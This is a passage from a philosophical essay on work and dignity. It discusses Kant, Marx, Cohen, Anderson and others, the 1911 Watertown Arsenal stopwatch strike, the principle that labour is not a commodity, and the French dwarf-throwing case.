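Kant may have been more worried about power than about poverty. Davies, in *Kant on civil self sufficiency*, argues that passive citizens are people who depend for their survival on a private individual's authority, and that Kant wanted to keep a kind of corruption out of lawmaking. Presumably, a master could gain extra votes by telling his servants how to vote. If Davies is right, Kant saw clearly that a job can put one person in another's power. He took this as a reason to exclude the worker from politics, when he could have taken it as a reason to limit the master's power. A secret ballot would also have made it harder for masters to control their servants' votes.

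### Marx on machines and morals

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the factory worker becomes an appendage of the machine. A weaver at a handloom decides when to throw the shuttle. At a power loom the machine sets the pace, and the weaver keeps it supplied and ties up broken threads. Much of her former skill is now in equipment her employer owns. In a passage of *Capital* that Gilabert quotes, Marx adds that capitalist methods of raising productivity "distort the worker into a fragment of a man". He also recalls Aristotle's remark about self-weaving shuttles, and replies that machinery has turned out to be the surest way of lengthening the working day.

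Marx also had an account of what employers gain. They buy a worker's labour power, her capacity to work, for a day. Suppose a spinner needs five hours to produce goods worth as much as her daily wage, but works for eight. In the other three hours she performs what Marx calls surplus labour, and her employer keeps the product. This is exploitation in Marx's technical sense, even if the employer pays the full market wage. Many economists reject the theory of value behind this calculation, but Gilabert points out that one can make the same point without it, by saying only that workers produce things of value and somebody else keeps some of them.

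Marx argues that the spinner agrees to this because she owns her labour power but no means of production. *Comparing socialism and capitalism* (2023) treats workers' ownership of their labour power as a defining feature of capitalism, since under slavery and feudalism other people had a legal claim to it. No law forces the spinner to work for any mill. She does so because she has no other way to live, a pressure Marx calls "the silent compulsion of economic relations".

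Marx distrusted moral language, even though all this sounds like a moral complaint. When he drafted the rules of the First International, a federation of workers' organisations, in 1864, his colleagues made him include phrases about duty, right, morality and justice. He told Engels he had placed them where they could do no harm. He thought ideas of fairness usually reflect the economic system people live under. A factory owner, for example, sincerely believes he has paid a fair wage, and by the standards of the market he has. Marx also thought preaching about justice distracted people from studying how society could change.

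The first of these reasons is a good reason to suspect any particular claim about fairness, including an employer's talk of dignity, but it doesn't show that all such claims are false. Marx himself used loaded terms when he wrote of capitalists degrading workers and subjecting them to despotism. Gilabert agrees with the political theorist Norman Geras that Marx held strong views about justice without fully realising it. Someone can predict what capitalism will do without appealing to morality, but objecting to it requires a premise about how people ought to be treated. Several German philosophers of the next generation looked for one in Kant.

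### Hermann Cohen's argument for socialism

The most important of them was Hermann Cohen (1842–1918), who called Kant "the true and real originator of German socialism". His remarks on labour are spread over several books, from which Widmer (2024), in *Hermann Cohen’s Neo-Kantian Ethical Socialism*, translates the main passages. With a few missing steps supplied, they give roughly this argument:

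1. Every person is an end in itself, so it is wrong to use anyone merely as a means.
2. Things have a market price. Persons have dignity instead.
3. Under capitalism, firms deal with workers only as "labour values", priced items that serve the accumulation of capital.
4. Dealing with a person only as a labour value is using that person merely as a means.
5. So capitalist firms wrong their workers. (From 1, 3 and 4.)
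6. The laws of property and contract that allow this are human creations, not laws of nature, and people can change them.
7. A just state makes laws under which everyone counts as an end, which includes having a part in setting the purposes one works for.
8. In production, workers have such a part only if they own the means of production together.
9. So the state should reform its laws until democratic workers' collectives own the means of production.

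Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, because of the word "only". As Kant saw, paying for labour doesn't by itself put a price on the labourer. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises was scathing about Cohen's argument in *Socialism* (1922), complaining that writers like Cohen judged the economy without having studied economics. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column on the dispute quotes him as saying that Cohen's contrast between the price of labour and the dignity of persons leads into "the abyss of Marxian phraseology". A better reply is that an employer who signs a contract with a worker thereby recognises him as a person who, unlike a machine, can refuse.

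This is a fair point about the signing of the contract, but Cohen can answer that an employer may recognise someone as a person when they sign and ignore the fact afterwards. He was also struck that the law lets a charitable foundation, which is really a sum of money, hold rights and act like a person, while the people who work for a company come to count as "mere things".

Premise 8 is harder to defend, partly because of Cohen's own views about trade unions. Orthodox Marxists of his time thought unions were useless or even harmful. Widmer explains that Cohen valued them because workers in a union deliberate together, and so act as beings who set their own ends. But if a union can give workers that role, they may not need to own the factory. A firm that had to agree its production plans with a strong union might satisfy premise 7 even if shareholders still owned all of it.

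Widmer thinks James Furner and Harry van der Linden miss Cohen's larger purpose when they read him as offering mainly a theory of labour. On her account, he wanted to give socialists an ethical way of understanding law and society that could compete with Marx's, and labour was his example. He cared about the rules of a society more than about what one individual does to another. He criticised Kant for asking whether a man may lie to a murderer at the door instead of asking what rule a just society would have about preventing murders.

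If she is right, an employer can't answer Cohen by being kind to workers, because the question is whether free and equal people could live under this law of contract. But a spinner would also find it harder to say who has wronged her, since the mill owner didn't write the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann Cohen* leaves both interpretations open and notes that Cohen influenced Eduard Bernstein, the German politician who wanted to reach socialism through reform.

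### Gilabert and the three charges

Gilabert's version is more explicit than Cohen's about what makes the treatment of workers wrong. He first distinguishes two senses of dignity. Status-dignity is a standing that everyone has, and condition-dignity is what people enjoy when others treat them as that standing requires. A foreman can take away a worker's condition-dignity but not her status-dignity. The distinction makes it consistent to say that a factory robs people of their dignity and that they deserve better because of their dignity.

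Gilabert also thinks Kant's basis for dignity is too narrow. Kant grounds it in rational agency, above all in the capacity for moral reasoning. Gilabert adds other valuable capacities, including sentience and the capacity for creative and cooperative work. Respecting people then means helping them develop and use these capacities as well as leaving them free to choose. On this basis, he brings three of Marx's charges.

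The charge of exploitation is that capitalists use their stronger bargaining position to get more out of workers than workers ought to give. Gilabert writes that employers who compete for profit care about a worker's freedom and well-being only as far as doing so is profitable: "Workers have price, not dignity, for them." This is surely false as a claim about every employer's feelings, but it is more plausible as a claim about competition, since an owner who spends far more on his staff than his rivals do may go out of business.

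Gilabert appeals to domination to answer the objection that workers sign freely. He holds that consent doesn't authorise the result when someone gives it out of deep vulnerability to a much stronger party. He argues that capitalists have more power than workers when they hire, when their managers give orders, and when governments write labour law, because capitalists can influence governments through donations, the media and the threat to move their money elsewhere. This conflicts with Kant's idea that nobody should be able to bind me to more than I can bind them to in return.

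The charge of alienation is that work stunts people. Some jobs are so repetitive, or leave so little to the worker's initiative, that she has no chance to use her best abilities. This seems a different sort of complaint, because it counts against bad jobs more than against wages. A box-folder in a cooperative may be as alienated as one in a private firm, and a salaried hospital surgeon may not be alienated at all.

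Gilabert's remedy is a socialism in which people contribute according to their abilities and receive according to their needs. He doesn't think this requires central planning, and mentions cooperatives and market socialism as alternatives. But his charge of exploitation needs a figure for what workers ought to give, and he doesn't supply one, so nobody can say whether a particular employer takes too much. Suzanne Love's *Kant After Marx* (2017) instead bases the critique on Kant's political idea of freedom, which shifts attention from how much the worker gives to whose will she is under.

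### The case for the wage contract

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of voluntary exchange in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When two people trade, each uses the other, but each gains enough to be willing. Someone who knows what the other party wants from him and still thinks the deal worthwhile isn't being used merely as a means. The case is different if he doesn't know and would refuse if he did. On this view, an employer or government that overrides a worker's choice on the grounds that it knows better what suits her dignity fails to respect her.

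Nozick also argues that a worker who must take a job or starve chooses voluntarily, as long as the people whose actions narrowed her options acted within their rights. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who want to marry and who all agree on how to rank the possible partners by attractiveness. The top pair marry, then the second pair, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Their options are poor, but if they marry they do so voluntarily, because the others had every right to marry whom they liked.

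The last clause makes Nozick's conclusion depend on his theory of property. Socialists accept that people may choose whom to marry, but they doubt that a few people may own most of the land and factories. Nozick also accepted that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery, which Kant thought no one could do. Anyone who agrees with Kant that consent can't justify slavery has to explain why it can justify a contract that falls just short of slavery.

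Alan Wertheimer, another American philosopher, defended a more modest view in *Exploitation* (1996), which concentrates on deals that are unfair to one side but still leave that side better off. Suppose a woman earns 1.50 euros an hour sorting rubbish, and a factory offers her 3 euros, although it could pay 5 and still make a decent profit. If 5 euros is the fair wage, the factory exploits her, even though it doubles her income. A company that never builds in her town does nothing for her and wrongs nobody. It is hard to see how the factory can be acting worse than that company when she is glad it came. Wertheimer called this the nonworseness claim. He also warned that banning such deals may hurt the people a government wants to protect.

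This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to close the factory, but less of one for someone who wants it to pay more. People can acquire duties by entering a relationship they were free to avoid. Nobody has to hire a window cleaner, for example, but anyone who does must give him a safe ladder, even if he would rather work on an unsafe one than not have the job. In the same way, the factory may owe its workers a fair wage even though it owed them nothing before it arrived.

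Wertheimer suggested that a fair price is the one people would agree on in a competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's special weakness. By this standard, a poor worker on the going rate is not exploited. Gilabert would reply that the going rate is low because so many people own nothing except their labour. Their deepest disagreement is probably about the distribution of property, which Wertheimer's standard accepts as the background to a fair price and Gilabert objects to.

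### Anderson on private government

Elizabeth Anderson, an American political philosopher, instead locates the wrong in how firms govern their workers. In *Private Government* (2017) she observes that government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish them for disobeying, in firms as well as states. She calls a government private when those in charge treat their orders and punishments as none of the business of the people under them. Most American workplaces are like this. Her examples include Walmart, which forbade staff to chat on duty and called it "time theft", and Apple, which made shop workers queue, unpaid, to have their bags searched.

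Anderson does not object to wages or markets. She argues that Adam Smith and Thomas Paine supported free markets partly because they expected most people to end up working for themselves. Large factories ended that hope, but many people went on talking as if a job were a deal between two independent traders. She thinks the sale of labour matters mainly because of the powers the law attaches to it. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for almost any reason, including what they say or do in their own time.

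The usual reply is that workers can leave. Anderson says this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is exaggerated, since changing jobs is generally much easier than changing countries. In a comment in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for staff already pushes employers to offer a good deal of freedom. He also thinks workers want some of the rules, such as those that restrain unpleasant colleagues. His argument about competition is most convincing for workers whom several firms would like to hire. A cashier in a small town with one supermarket has much less bargaining power.

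Anderson would keep managers, because large organisations need people who can give instructions. But she wants limits on what they may order and, above all, a voice for workers in how the firm is run, such as through the representatives that German employees elect to company boards. Kant already moved in this direction when he held that a servant's work must be definite in amount and that the master isn't the only judge of whether he has abused his power. But he gave the servant no good way to make her own judgement count.

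### A laundry worker with and without savings

The arguments so far support different conclusions about who is wronged. One is that employers wrong all wage workers. Another is that they wrong only people who sell their labour because they need to. A third is that workers are wronged when they are subject to arbitrary command, whatever their reason for taking the job.

Suppose a woman irons sheets in a hospital laundry for 14 euros an hour. Her supervisor can change her shifts overnight without giving a reason. The table shows whether she is wronged on each view as her circumstances vary.

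| Her circumstances | If all wage labour wrongs workers | If only labour sold under need does | If only labour under arbitrary command does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings, no union, no right to contest orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Savings for two years, nothing else | Yes | No | Yes, while she stays |
| A union that bargains over pay, nothing else | Yes | Less clearly | Yes |
| A right to contest orders, nothing else | Yes | Yes | No, if she can really use it |
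| All three | Yes | No | No |

If all wage labour is wrong, the laundry can't remove the wrong by changing her pay or shifts, only by handing the business over to its staff. The view also condemns too much. It implies that a clinic wrongs a retired doctor with a good pension who takes a paid job there two mornings a week because she misses her patients. Cohen's argument reaches this conclusion only by assuming that anyone who buys labour treats the worker as nothing but labour, and the clinic needn't do that.

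The view about need explains the doctor's case well, and why savings matter. The union also helps the ironer, because the laundry can replace one ironer more easily than forty, although she still can't live without the job. But if need is the whole problem, the employer may not be responsible for solving it. A state that paid every adult enough to live on would remove the complaint without changing anything in the laundry. Her supervisor could keep cancelling her days off for no reason, and on this view she could leave but would have no grounds for objecting.

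An ironer with two years' savings seems to have grounds for complaint, which is the main reason to take Anderson's view seriously. She may like her colleagues and be good at the work, and she shouldn't have to give that up to escape a supervisor's whims. But the view doesn't address whether she should earn 14 euros or 9, and a laundry could hear every complaint patiently and still pay badly.

A worker's need for her wage and her employer's power to command her also make each other worse. Suppose the laundry gives her a right to contest orders but can dismiss her without a reason. She might use the right if she had savings, but without them she will obey because she has rent to pay. A rule against sacking workers who complain would probably help her more than another euro an hour.

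## The stopwatch at Watertown Arsenal and the rule that labour is not a commodity

In August 1911 Joseph Cooney, who made moulds in the foundry of the US Army's Watertown Arsenal near Boston, refused to let a man with a stopwatch time him. The officers in charge dismissed him, and the other moulders walked out. They came back within about a week. On 21 August the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate.

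The arsenal made gun carriages. General William Crozier, who ran the army's arsenals from Washington, wanted to cut their costs with the methods of the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor believed that every job has one best way of doing it, which managers can find by measurement, and he called this scientific management. His associate Carl Barth started work at Watertown in June 1909 and spent about two years on the machinery and the general organisation of the plant. The arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911 and turned to the foundry that summer.

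### How the arsenal timed and priced a job

In a time study, an observer splits a job into small movements. A moulder, for example, shovels sand into a frame, rams it down around a pattern, lifts the pattern out and tidies the hollow that molten metal will fill. The observer times each movement, leaves out any he thinks unnecessary and adds up the rest. The total is supposed to be the time a good worker needs.

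Watertown then added two-thirds to this total. If the study showed that a man could do a job in 30 minutes, the arsenal allowed him 50, and for every minute he saved it paid him an extra half-minute's wages. A man who finished in 30 minutes therefore earned 40 minutes' pay, a third more than his usual rate. If he took an hour, he still got his ordinary day rate. Crozier said in 1913 that nobody had lost his job for failing to earn a bonus.

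By Crozier's figures, machinists on bonus work earned on average 24 per cent above the day rate. A comparison of about sixty jobs showed that each man produced roughly two and a half times as much as before. If both figures hold for the same work, the labour cost of each piece fell by about half while the man's hourly pay rose by about a quarter. Foremen also received bonuses based on how well their men did.

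Hugh Aitken, who wrote the standard history of the strike, doubted some of the arsenal's other savings. Acquisition Talk's *Lessons from scientific management of US Army arsenals* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he argues that estimates of material costs fell only because the earlier estimates had been bad. He found no evidence that the arsenal got more output from a dollar's worth of raw material.

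### The moulders' complaint

The day before the walkout, the arsenal's time-study man, Dwight Merrick, timed a moulder making a part for a pack saddle. By Aitken's account, another moulder timed the same job with an ordinary watch and got about 50 minutes, roughly twice what Merrick thought it should take. The moulders decided that Merrick didn't understand foundry work.

The workers met that evening and wrote a petition. They called the stopwatch "the limit of our endurance" and "un-American in principle", and said it was humiliating to men who had always given the government their best. They didn't ask for more money. Some of them probably worried about pay, since employers at the time often cut pay rates once workers had shown how fast they could work, but a larger bonus would not have addressed the objections in their petition.

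Runners don't feel humiliated when someone times them, so the watch itself can't be the whole explanation. A runner wants to know her time and has usually asked to be timed. Merrick timed the moulders for the arsenal's purposes, and they had no say in whether he did so or what he concluded. Timing them also implied that they had been slacking. Taylor did think most workers slacked, and he thought it sensible under the old ways of paying wages.

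The later complaints about health are harder to assess. In June 1913, 349 of the arsenal's roughly 600 employees petitioned against the system, and their unions claimed that most of the men were failing in health. Crozier replied that nobody he asked would confirm it. He also had ten machine jobs examined, and in nine of them the machine ran by itself for 35 to 80 per cent of the time while the machinist watched. This is decent evidence about machinists but little evidence about moulders, who worked by hand. The workers' opinion of the system is also unclear. Several hundred men at another arsenal, Frankford in Philadelphia, petitioned in 1915 to keep it, and outsiders or superiors had probably encouraged both petitions.

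### What Taylor told the committee

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Taylor and other systems of shop management* (1912) contains the committee's hearings, held from October 1911 to February 1912, in three volumes. Testifying in January, Taylor said that scientific management required "a complete mental revolution" and was not a matter of holding a stopwatch on a man. In this revolution, he said, employers and workers would stop fighting over the surplus and instead make it so large that neither had any reason to fight. According to *A Mental Revolution*, a later collection of essays on his influence, many employers used the time studies without the rest of his system, which helped make the system unpopular with unions.

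Taylor's favourite example came from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where men carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a ramp into railway wagons. Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker* recounts that they were loading an average of 12.5 tons a day for $1.15, and that Taylor calculated a first-class man could load 47 or 48. A man who managed it earned $1.85, about 60 per cent more, while the company's labour cost per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. Taylor estimated that only one in eight of the original men had the endurance for it.

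Taylor also told the committee how he had set the size of a bonus. He put small groups of men on different premiums for six months. Almost all those who got 15 or 20 per cent extra asked to go back to their old conditions. At 25 per cent, more than half stayed; at 30 per cent, all but one did; and at 35 per cent, everybody did. "I call that a scientific experiment," he said. The experiment measured the smallest bonus for which men would put up with the work, much as the courier's app estimated the lowest fee she would take. An employer can use that figure in bargaining, but it doesn't show what share of the gain the men should have.

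Taylor was more persuasive about foremen. In an ordinary shop of the time, a foreman could set the pace by guesswork and give the good jobs to his friends. Taylor wanted to divide the foreman's work among eight specialists, and he told the committee that exact knowledge should replace the personal opinions of both bosses and workmen. A machinist with an allowance of 50 minutes on a written card knows what the arsenal expects of him, and the laundry worker whose supervisor changes her shifts overnight might prefer that certainty.

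But the people who did the measuring worked for management, and a worker who thought a measurement was wrong had nobody else to go to. The committee's chairman asked Taylor whether employers who adopted the system for profit would voluntarily follow the golden rule. Taylor replied, "If they had any sense, they would" (Copley, 1923, *Frederick W. Taylor*). He thought collective bargaining would become "a matter of trifling importance", though he saw no reason to prevent it if the men wanted it.

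Some workers did like the system. Edith Wyatt, an investigator for a magazine publisher, studied a New Jersey cotton mill that one of Taylor's followers had reorganised, and visited 30 of its women workers at home. Nearly all were pleased with the system. One winder complained about having to stamp on pedals, and Wyatt thought she was right. Wyatt told the committee that an organisation through which the women could state their grievances would have helped everyone, including the engineers.

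### Separating planning from performing

Taylor's supporters said openly that workers would not plan their own work. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, headed one section of *Scientific Management and Railroads*, his 1911 brief for a case about railway rates, "Scientific Management Demands the Separation of Planning from Performing". In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) contrasts the best kind of ordinary management, in which workers "give their best initiative" and get some reward for it, with his own system, in which the planning department works out the method and the worker follows an instruction card. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, workers had to give up "all claims to autonomy or discretion in their work".

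Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, made the classic objection to Taylor's methods in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A moulder's skill consists largely of knowing what to do when the sand is too damp or the pattern sticks. An observer watches him and writes down what he can of this knowledge for the planning office, which sends it back to the moulder as an order. The firm then needs only his physical labour, because it already has the use of his judgement. Taylor wrote that a man suited to handling pig iron would be "so stupid and so phlegmatic" that his mind resembled an ox's. In his account of the Bethlehem experiment, the chosen labourer must walk when told to walk, rest when told to rest, and not talk back.

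This complaint differs from the one about consent. If the moulder understands the scheme, likes the bonus and is free to refuse, the scheme meets most of the consent tests. His employer may still have organised the work as though he couldn't think, and on Kant's view that would matter even if nobody was merely using him.

Taylor answered that surgeons learn in the same way. Nobody lets a young surgeon invent his own method of amputation. His teachers show him the best one in detail, and he can then use his originality to improve on it. In a passage that Copley quotes, Taylor insists that each man "preserves his individuality" although many others control his work.

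The comparison does show that following instructions is not in itself an insult. A violinist plays the notes in front of her and stops when the conductor stops. But a surgeon who finds an unexpected artery departs from the procedure, and his colleagues would fault him if he didn't. He also knows the reasons for the procedure. So the objection is strongest where a worker must follow the instruction card even when it is plainly wrong, and cannot get it corrected.

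One manager had tried giving workers that power. David Van Alstyne told the federal Commission on Industrial Relations about an agreement he had made with a union of moulders and blacksmiths. The company set standard times by having a demonstrator do each job, and paid bonuses on top of a day's wages. The shop committee could object to a standard time whenever it liked. If the committee and the managers couldn't agree, Van Alstyne and the head of the union would decide together, though Van Alstyne said they never had to. The company still planned the work and judged what the maximum output was, but these moulders had a regular way to dispute a time, while the men at Watertown had to strike.

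### Congress takes away the watch

The House committee concluded that the system was too new for anyone to judge its effects on health and pay, and recommended no legislation. Its chairman, William B. Wilson, a former miners' leader, was dissatisfied and backed a bill to prohibit stopwatch studies of government employees in his *Report favoring H. 25305*. The Congressional Record (1912) lists a petition from a machinists' lodge in Denver for two similar measures, known as "the anti-Taylor system bills".

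None of these bills became law, but in March 1915 Congress added a ban to the bills that funded the Army and Navy. The US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the Army provision, known as the Deitrick Amendment. In a resolution reprinted in *The National Chamber of Commerce*, the Chamber complained that the amendment would forbid the government to study efficiency or reward "improvement in skill and effort".

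The U.S. Congress renewed the restriction in later spending acts. One of them barred the use of public money for the salary of any manager or foreman while he timed an employee's job "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". It also barred using public money for bonuses on top of regular wages, except for suggestions that improved the plant or saved it money, so the government could pay workers extra for useful ideas but not for working faster.

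Congress dealt with the humiliation the moulders had complained of, but it also took away a bonus that many machinists were glad to have. It did much less to restrict how managers planned the work. Arsenal managers could still write instruction cards and tell the men to follow them, as long as nobody timed them with a stopwatch. Private employers could still use both the stopwatch and the bonus.

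### Labour as a commodity

Five months before the stopwatch ban, the same Congress had passed the Clayton Act, section 6 of which begins: "The labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce." The sentence was meant to help protect unions from antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited combinations in restraint of trade, and courts had applied it to unions. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed a hat manufacturer to sue union members for damages over a boycott. If labour is a commodity, workers who refuse to sell it below a certain wage look like coal dealers fixing the price of coal. Section 6 therefore adds that the antitrust laws do not forbid labour organisations to exist or pursue their lawful aims.

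Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, called this labour's Magna Carta, but he was too optimistic. Agreeing that labour was not a commodity didn't settle what workers were allowed to do together. In *Duplex Printing Press Co. v. Deering* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the section didn't protect a union that had organised a boycott of a manufacturer's presses.

The phrase was older than the Act. The legal scholar Paul O'Higgins traced it to a speech that the Irish economist John Kells Ingram gave to the British Trades Union Congress in Dublin in 1880. It entered international law after the First World War, when the signatories of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) adopted as a guiding principle, in Article 427, that labour "should not be regarded merely as a commodity or article of commerce". The draft from the commission on the labour clauses, which Gompers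 had chaired, did not include "merely". As in Kant's formula, the word limits the prohibition, and it left governments free to let people buy and sell labour.

The treaty also listed what this involved in practice: a right of association, a wage that could support a reasonable life, an eight-hour day or 48-hour week, a weekly rest day, an end to child labour, equal pay for men and women for work of equal value, fair treatment of foreign workers, and inspectors to enforce the rules. The signatories had to apply these only as far as their circumstances allowed, so they could easily find excuses not to comply.

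In 1944 the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the treaty had founded, restated its aims in the Declaration of Philadelphia. The delegates dropped the treaty's "merely" and made "labour is not a commodity" the first principle. They added that all human beings have the right to pursue their well-being "in conditions of freedom and dignity".

Taken literally, the shorter sentence is false, or at least odd, since people buy labour every day and its price moves with supply and demand. The economic historian Karl Polanyi suggested a better reading in *The Great Transformation*, also published in 1944. He called labour a "fictitious commodity" because nobody produces it for sale and it can't be separated from the life of the person who does it. A merchant can leave unsold copper in a warehouse until the price recovers, but a moulder with no work this month still has to eat. A moulder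 who does find work has to spend the day where the employer wants, whereas the merchant doesn't have to go with the copper.

A state that accepts the principle, then, can't leave everything to the market price. It has to let workers organise and set minimum standards for pay, hours and safety, below which no agreement is valid. But the principle doesn't settle how high those standards should be, whether firms may dismiss people without a reason, or who should own the factory, so a social democrat and a fairly cautious liberal could both accept it.

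The rule also barely covers what the work is like. The men at Watertown had a guaranteed day rate, moderate hours and a union, which was most of what the drafters at Versailles wanted, but they still found the stopwatch humiliating. The Declaration of Philadelphia goes a little further, since one of the aims it sets for the ILO is to help workers into jobs where they have the satisfaction of using their full skill. But that is a policy goal, so a worker with a boring job couldn't sue her employer over it.

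### Bowie's conditions for meaningful work

The American philosopher Norman Bowie thinks employers do owe their workers something of this kind. He set out the argument in *A Kantian Theory of Meaningful Work* (1998). As he interprets the Formula of Humanity, a firm must not coerce or deceive its workers, and it must also support their capacity to reason and to run their own lives. Work is meaningful in his sense if it meets six conditions:

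1. The worker enters into it freely.
2. It lets her exercise autonomy and independence.
3. It enables her to develop her rational capacities.
4. It pays enough for her physical welfare.
5. It supports her moral development.
6. It isn't paternalistic, in that it doesn't interfere with her own idea of how to be happy.

Bowie's conditions concern what a job allows the worker to do, which an outsider can check, and none of them requires her to find it fulfilling. The pig-iron handler at Bethlehem meets the condition about pay but clearly fails the ones about independence and reasoning. A machinist at Watertown who could hope to become one of the specialist foremen does better, but only if there are enough of those posts.

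The usual objection is that respecting people means letting them choose, and some people choose dull work. A night watchman may want a quiet job because he is writing a novel. A woman with three children may prefer a packing job she can forget about at five o'clock to a more interesting one she would have to think about at home. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that workers can already get meaningful work by accepting lower wages. If they would rather have the money, it is hard to see how a philosopher respects them by overruling them. Bowie's own sixth condition seems to support the objection, since an employer who insists on developing a worker's mind when she wants to be left alone is being paternalistic.

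Bowie can reply that he is describing what employers should offer, and that nobody has to accept it. This answers the case of the watchman. It helps less with a packing plant that could make its jobs more varied only by paying everybody less, because the workers who want variety and the workers who want higher pay can't both get what they want. Letting them vote would be more respectful than applying a theory of meaningful work.

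Adina Schwartz, another American philosopher, argued in *Meaningful Work* (1982) that routine jobs damage workers' ability to choose. If people spend years carrying out other people's plans, they may get worse at making their own. There is some evidence for this. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler followed a group of American men for ten years and found that those with more complex work became more intellectually flexible, even after allowing for how flexible they had been at the start. The effect was modest, and more flexible men also moved into more complex jobs. The study doesn't show that a dull job makes anyone incapable of deciding to keep it, but it does mean that someone who takes a dull job at twenty may end up less intellectually flexible than they would have been in a more complex one.

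The freedom to choose dull work also doesn't justify what happened at Watertown. The moulders had learned a skilled trade in which they decided for themselves how to make a mould, and the arsenal was about to turn that into a different job without asking them.

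## The French ban on dwarf-throwing and the dispute over what dignity is

The moulders at Watertown found their treatment humiliating, and their managers couldn't see why. Eighty years later, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, was happy with his job and objected when a mayor, a government minister and eventually France's highest administrative court decided that it offended human dignity.

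From July 1991 a company called Fun Production took Wackenheim around discotheques, where customers threw him onto an air bed. He wore a padded suit copied from American football, and the customers, who were often more or less drunk, picked him up by a handle, like a suitcase. The French record for a throw was 3.30 metres. Wackenheim said he had been lonely and unemployed before joining the troupe, but now earned 20,000 francs a month, more than three times the minimum wage, and had real ambitions for the first time in his life. These details come from Frydman (1995), *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, the published advice of the member of the court who recommended how to decide the case.

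### The mayor's ban and the court's reasons

On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show planned for that day. The mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another in January. Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won, for different reasons. The court in Marseille thought the show did not offend human dignity. The court in Versailles held that even if it did, a mayor could ban it only if local circumstances made it a threat to public order. After the Versailles decision, *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Wackenheim would be back at work the next month.

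Both towns appealed. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which French mayors have the power to protect. It found that the show's very purpose offended dignity, because the show used a disabled person as a projectile and presented him to the public as disabled. The mayor could therefore ban it even though Wackenheim took part freely, earned money from it and wore safety equipment. The case is now famous in France, and in October 2025 the town of Morsang-sur-Orge marked its thirtieth anniversary with several days of talks on human dignity (Morsang-sur-Orge 2025).

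Frydman gave fuller reasons than the judges did. He argued that the audience came to see someone throw a person without any regard for him, not to see how far a weight could fly, and that the advertising made clear this person would be a dwarf. He thought the appeal lay in a half-conscious belief that disabled people are second-rate human beings. He denied that the show was like a circus's human cannonball and stressed that the throwers were spectators, not professional performers.

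Frydman objected mainly to what the customers were doing and why they enjoyed it. If that matters so much, a fairly small change might have removed the wrong. Suppose trained acrobats had thrown Wackenheim in a routine he had helped devise. He would have spent as long in the air, but nobody would have invited drunken strangers to handle a disabled man roughly.

Frydman admitted that Wackenheim's story was morally embarrassing, but he considered Wackenheim's consent irrelevant. He argued that agreeing to a beating doesn't make it legal, and that the state already protects people against themselves by requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. He thought the wage made matters worse, because dignity must stay outside commerce. The comparison with seat belts is weak. A seat belt protects a driver from an injury he wants to avoid, and wearing it is barely an inconvenience. Wackenheim wasn't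 complaining of any injury, and the ban took away his living.

Frydman also had a better argument, which concerned other people with dwarfism and didn't require anyone to tell Wackenheim that he had misunderstood his own dignity. Their national association had publicly condemned the shows, saying that everyone would protest if someone did the same to an animal. Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism, had also condemned them publicly. Other people with dwarfism hadn't agreed to the shows and earned nothing from them. Wackenheim's consent doesn't excuse a customer who enjoys a show and then picks up a stranger with dwarfism in the street. Frydman offered little evidence, however, that the shows had such effects.

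### "Dignity consists in having a job"

Wackenheim took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He had been out of work since Fun Production gave up the shows. The Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records that he said there was no work for dwarfs in France and that his job did not offend human dignity, "since dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether mayors would now become censors of morality and whether courts would rule on citizens' happiness.

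The French government replied that the bans acknowledged his right to respect as a human being. It added that it would be shocking to give up such a basic principle for one man's material interests. It also pointed out that the Covenant doesn't protect the freedom to choose one's work.

The Committee never ruled on whether taking away his job had injured his dignity. It rejected most of his claims on technical grounds, such as his failure to raise his right to private life in the French courts. It examined only his claim of discrimination and found no violation. It reasoned that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because they were the only people who could be thrown, and that the ban was necessary for public order, which included considerations of dignity.

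This is a strange defence of the ban, because it relies on the size of people with dwarfism to explain why the ban covers only them. Frydman had insisted that the show was degrading because of the contempt behind it, and that the performer's light weight did not explain its appeal. If he was right, the better answer to the charge of discrimination would have been that the ban protected people with dwarfism from discrimination by everyone else. Wackenheim could still have replied that only he lost work because of this protection. Frydman noted that the interior minister, who had urged mayors to ban the shows, would have had trouble finding Wackenheim another job, since the minister's own police had a minimum height requirement.

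*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* interprets the dispute as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency. Wackenheim would probably have disagreed, since he also appealed to dignity. He thought it included being able to decide how to live and to support himself, while the mayor thought it was a standing that Wackenheim shared with everyone else and couldn't give up, even for 20,000 francs a month. The legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword call these two conceptions "dignity as empowerment" and "dignity as constraint". The French court described much the same two meanings in a 2010 study of whether the state could ban full-face veils, and it advised against relying on dignity partly for that reason.

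### What Kantians owe themselves

Kant's theory contains both ideas. He based dignity on the capacity to reason and to act on one's own principles, which suggests that others should respect Wackenheim's choice. But he also held that people have duties to themselves and can violate their own dignity.

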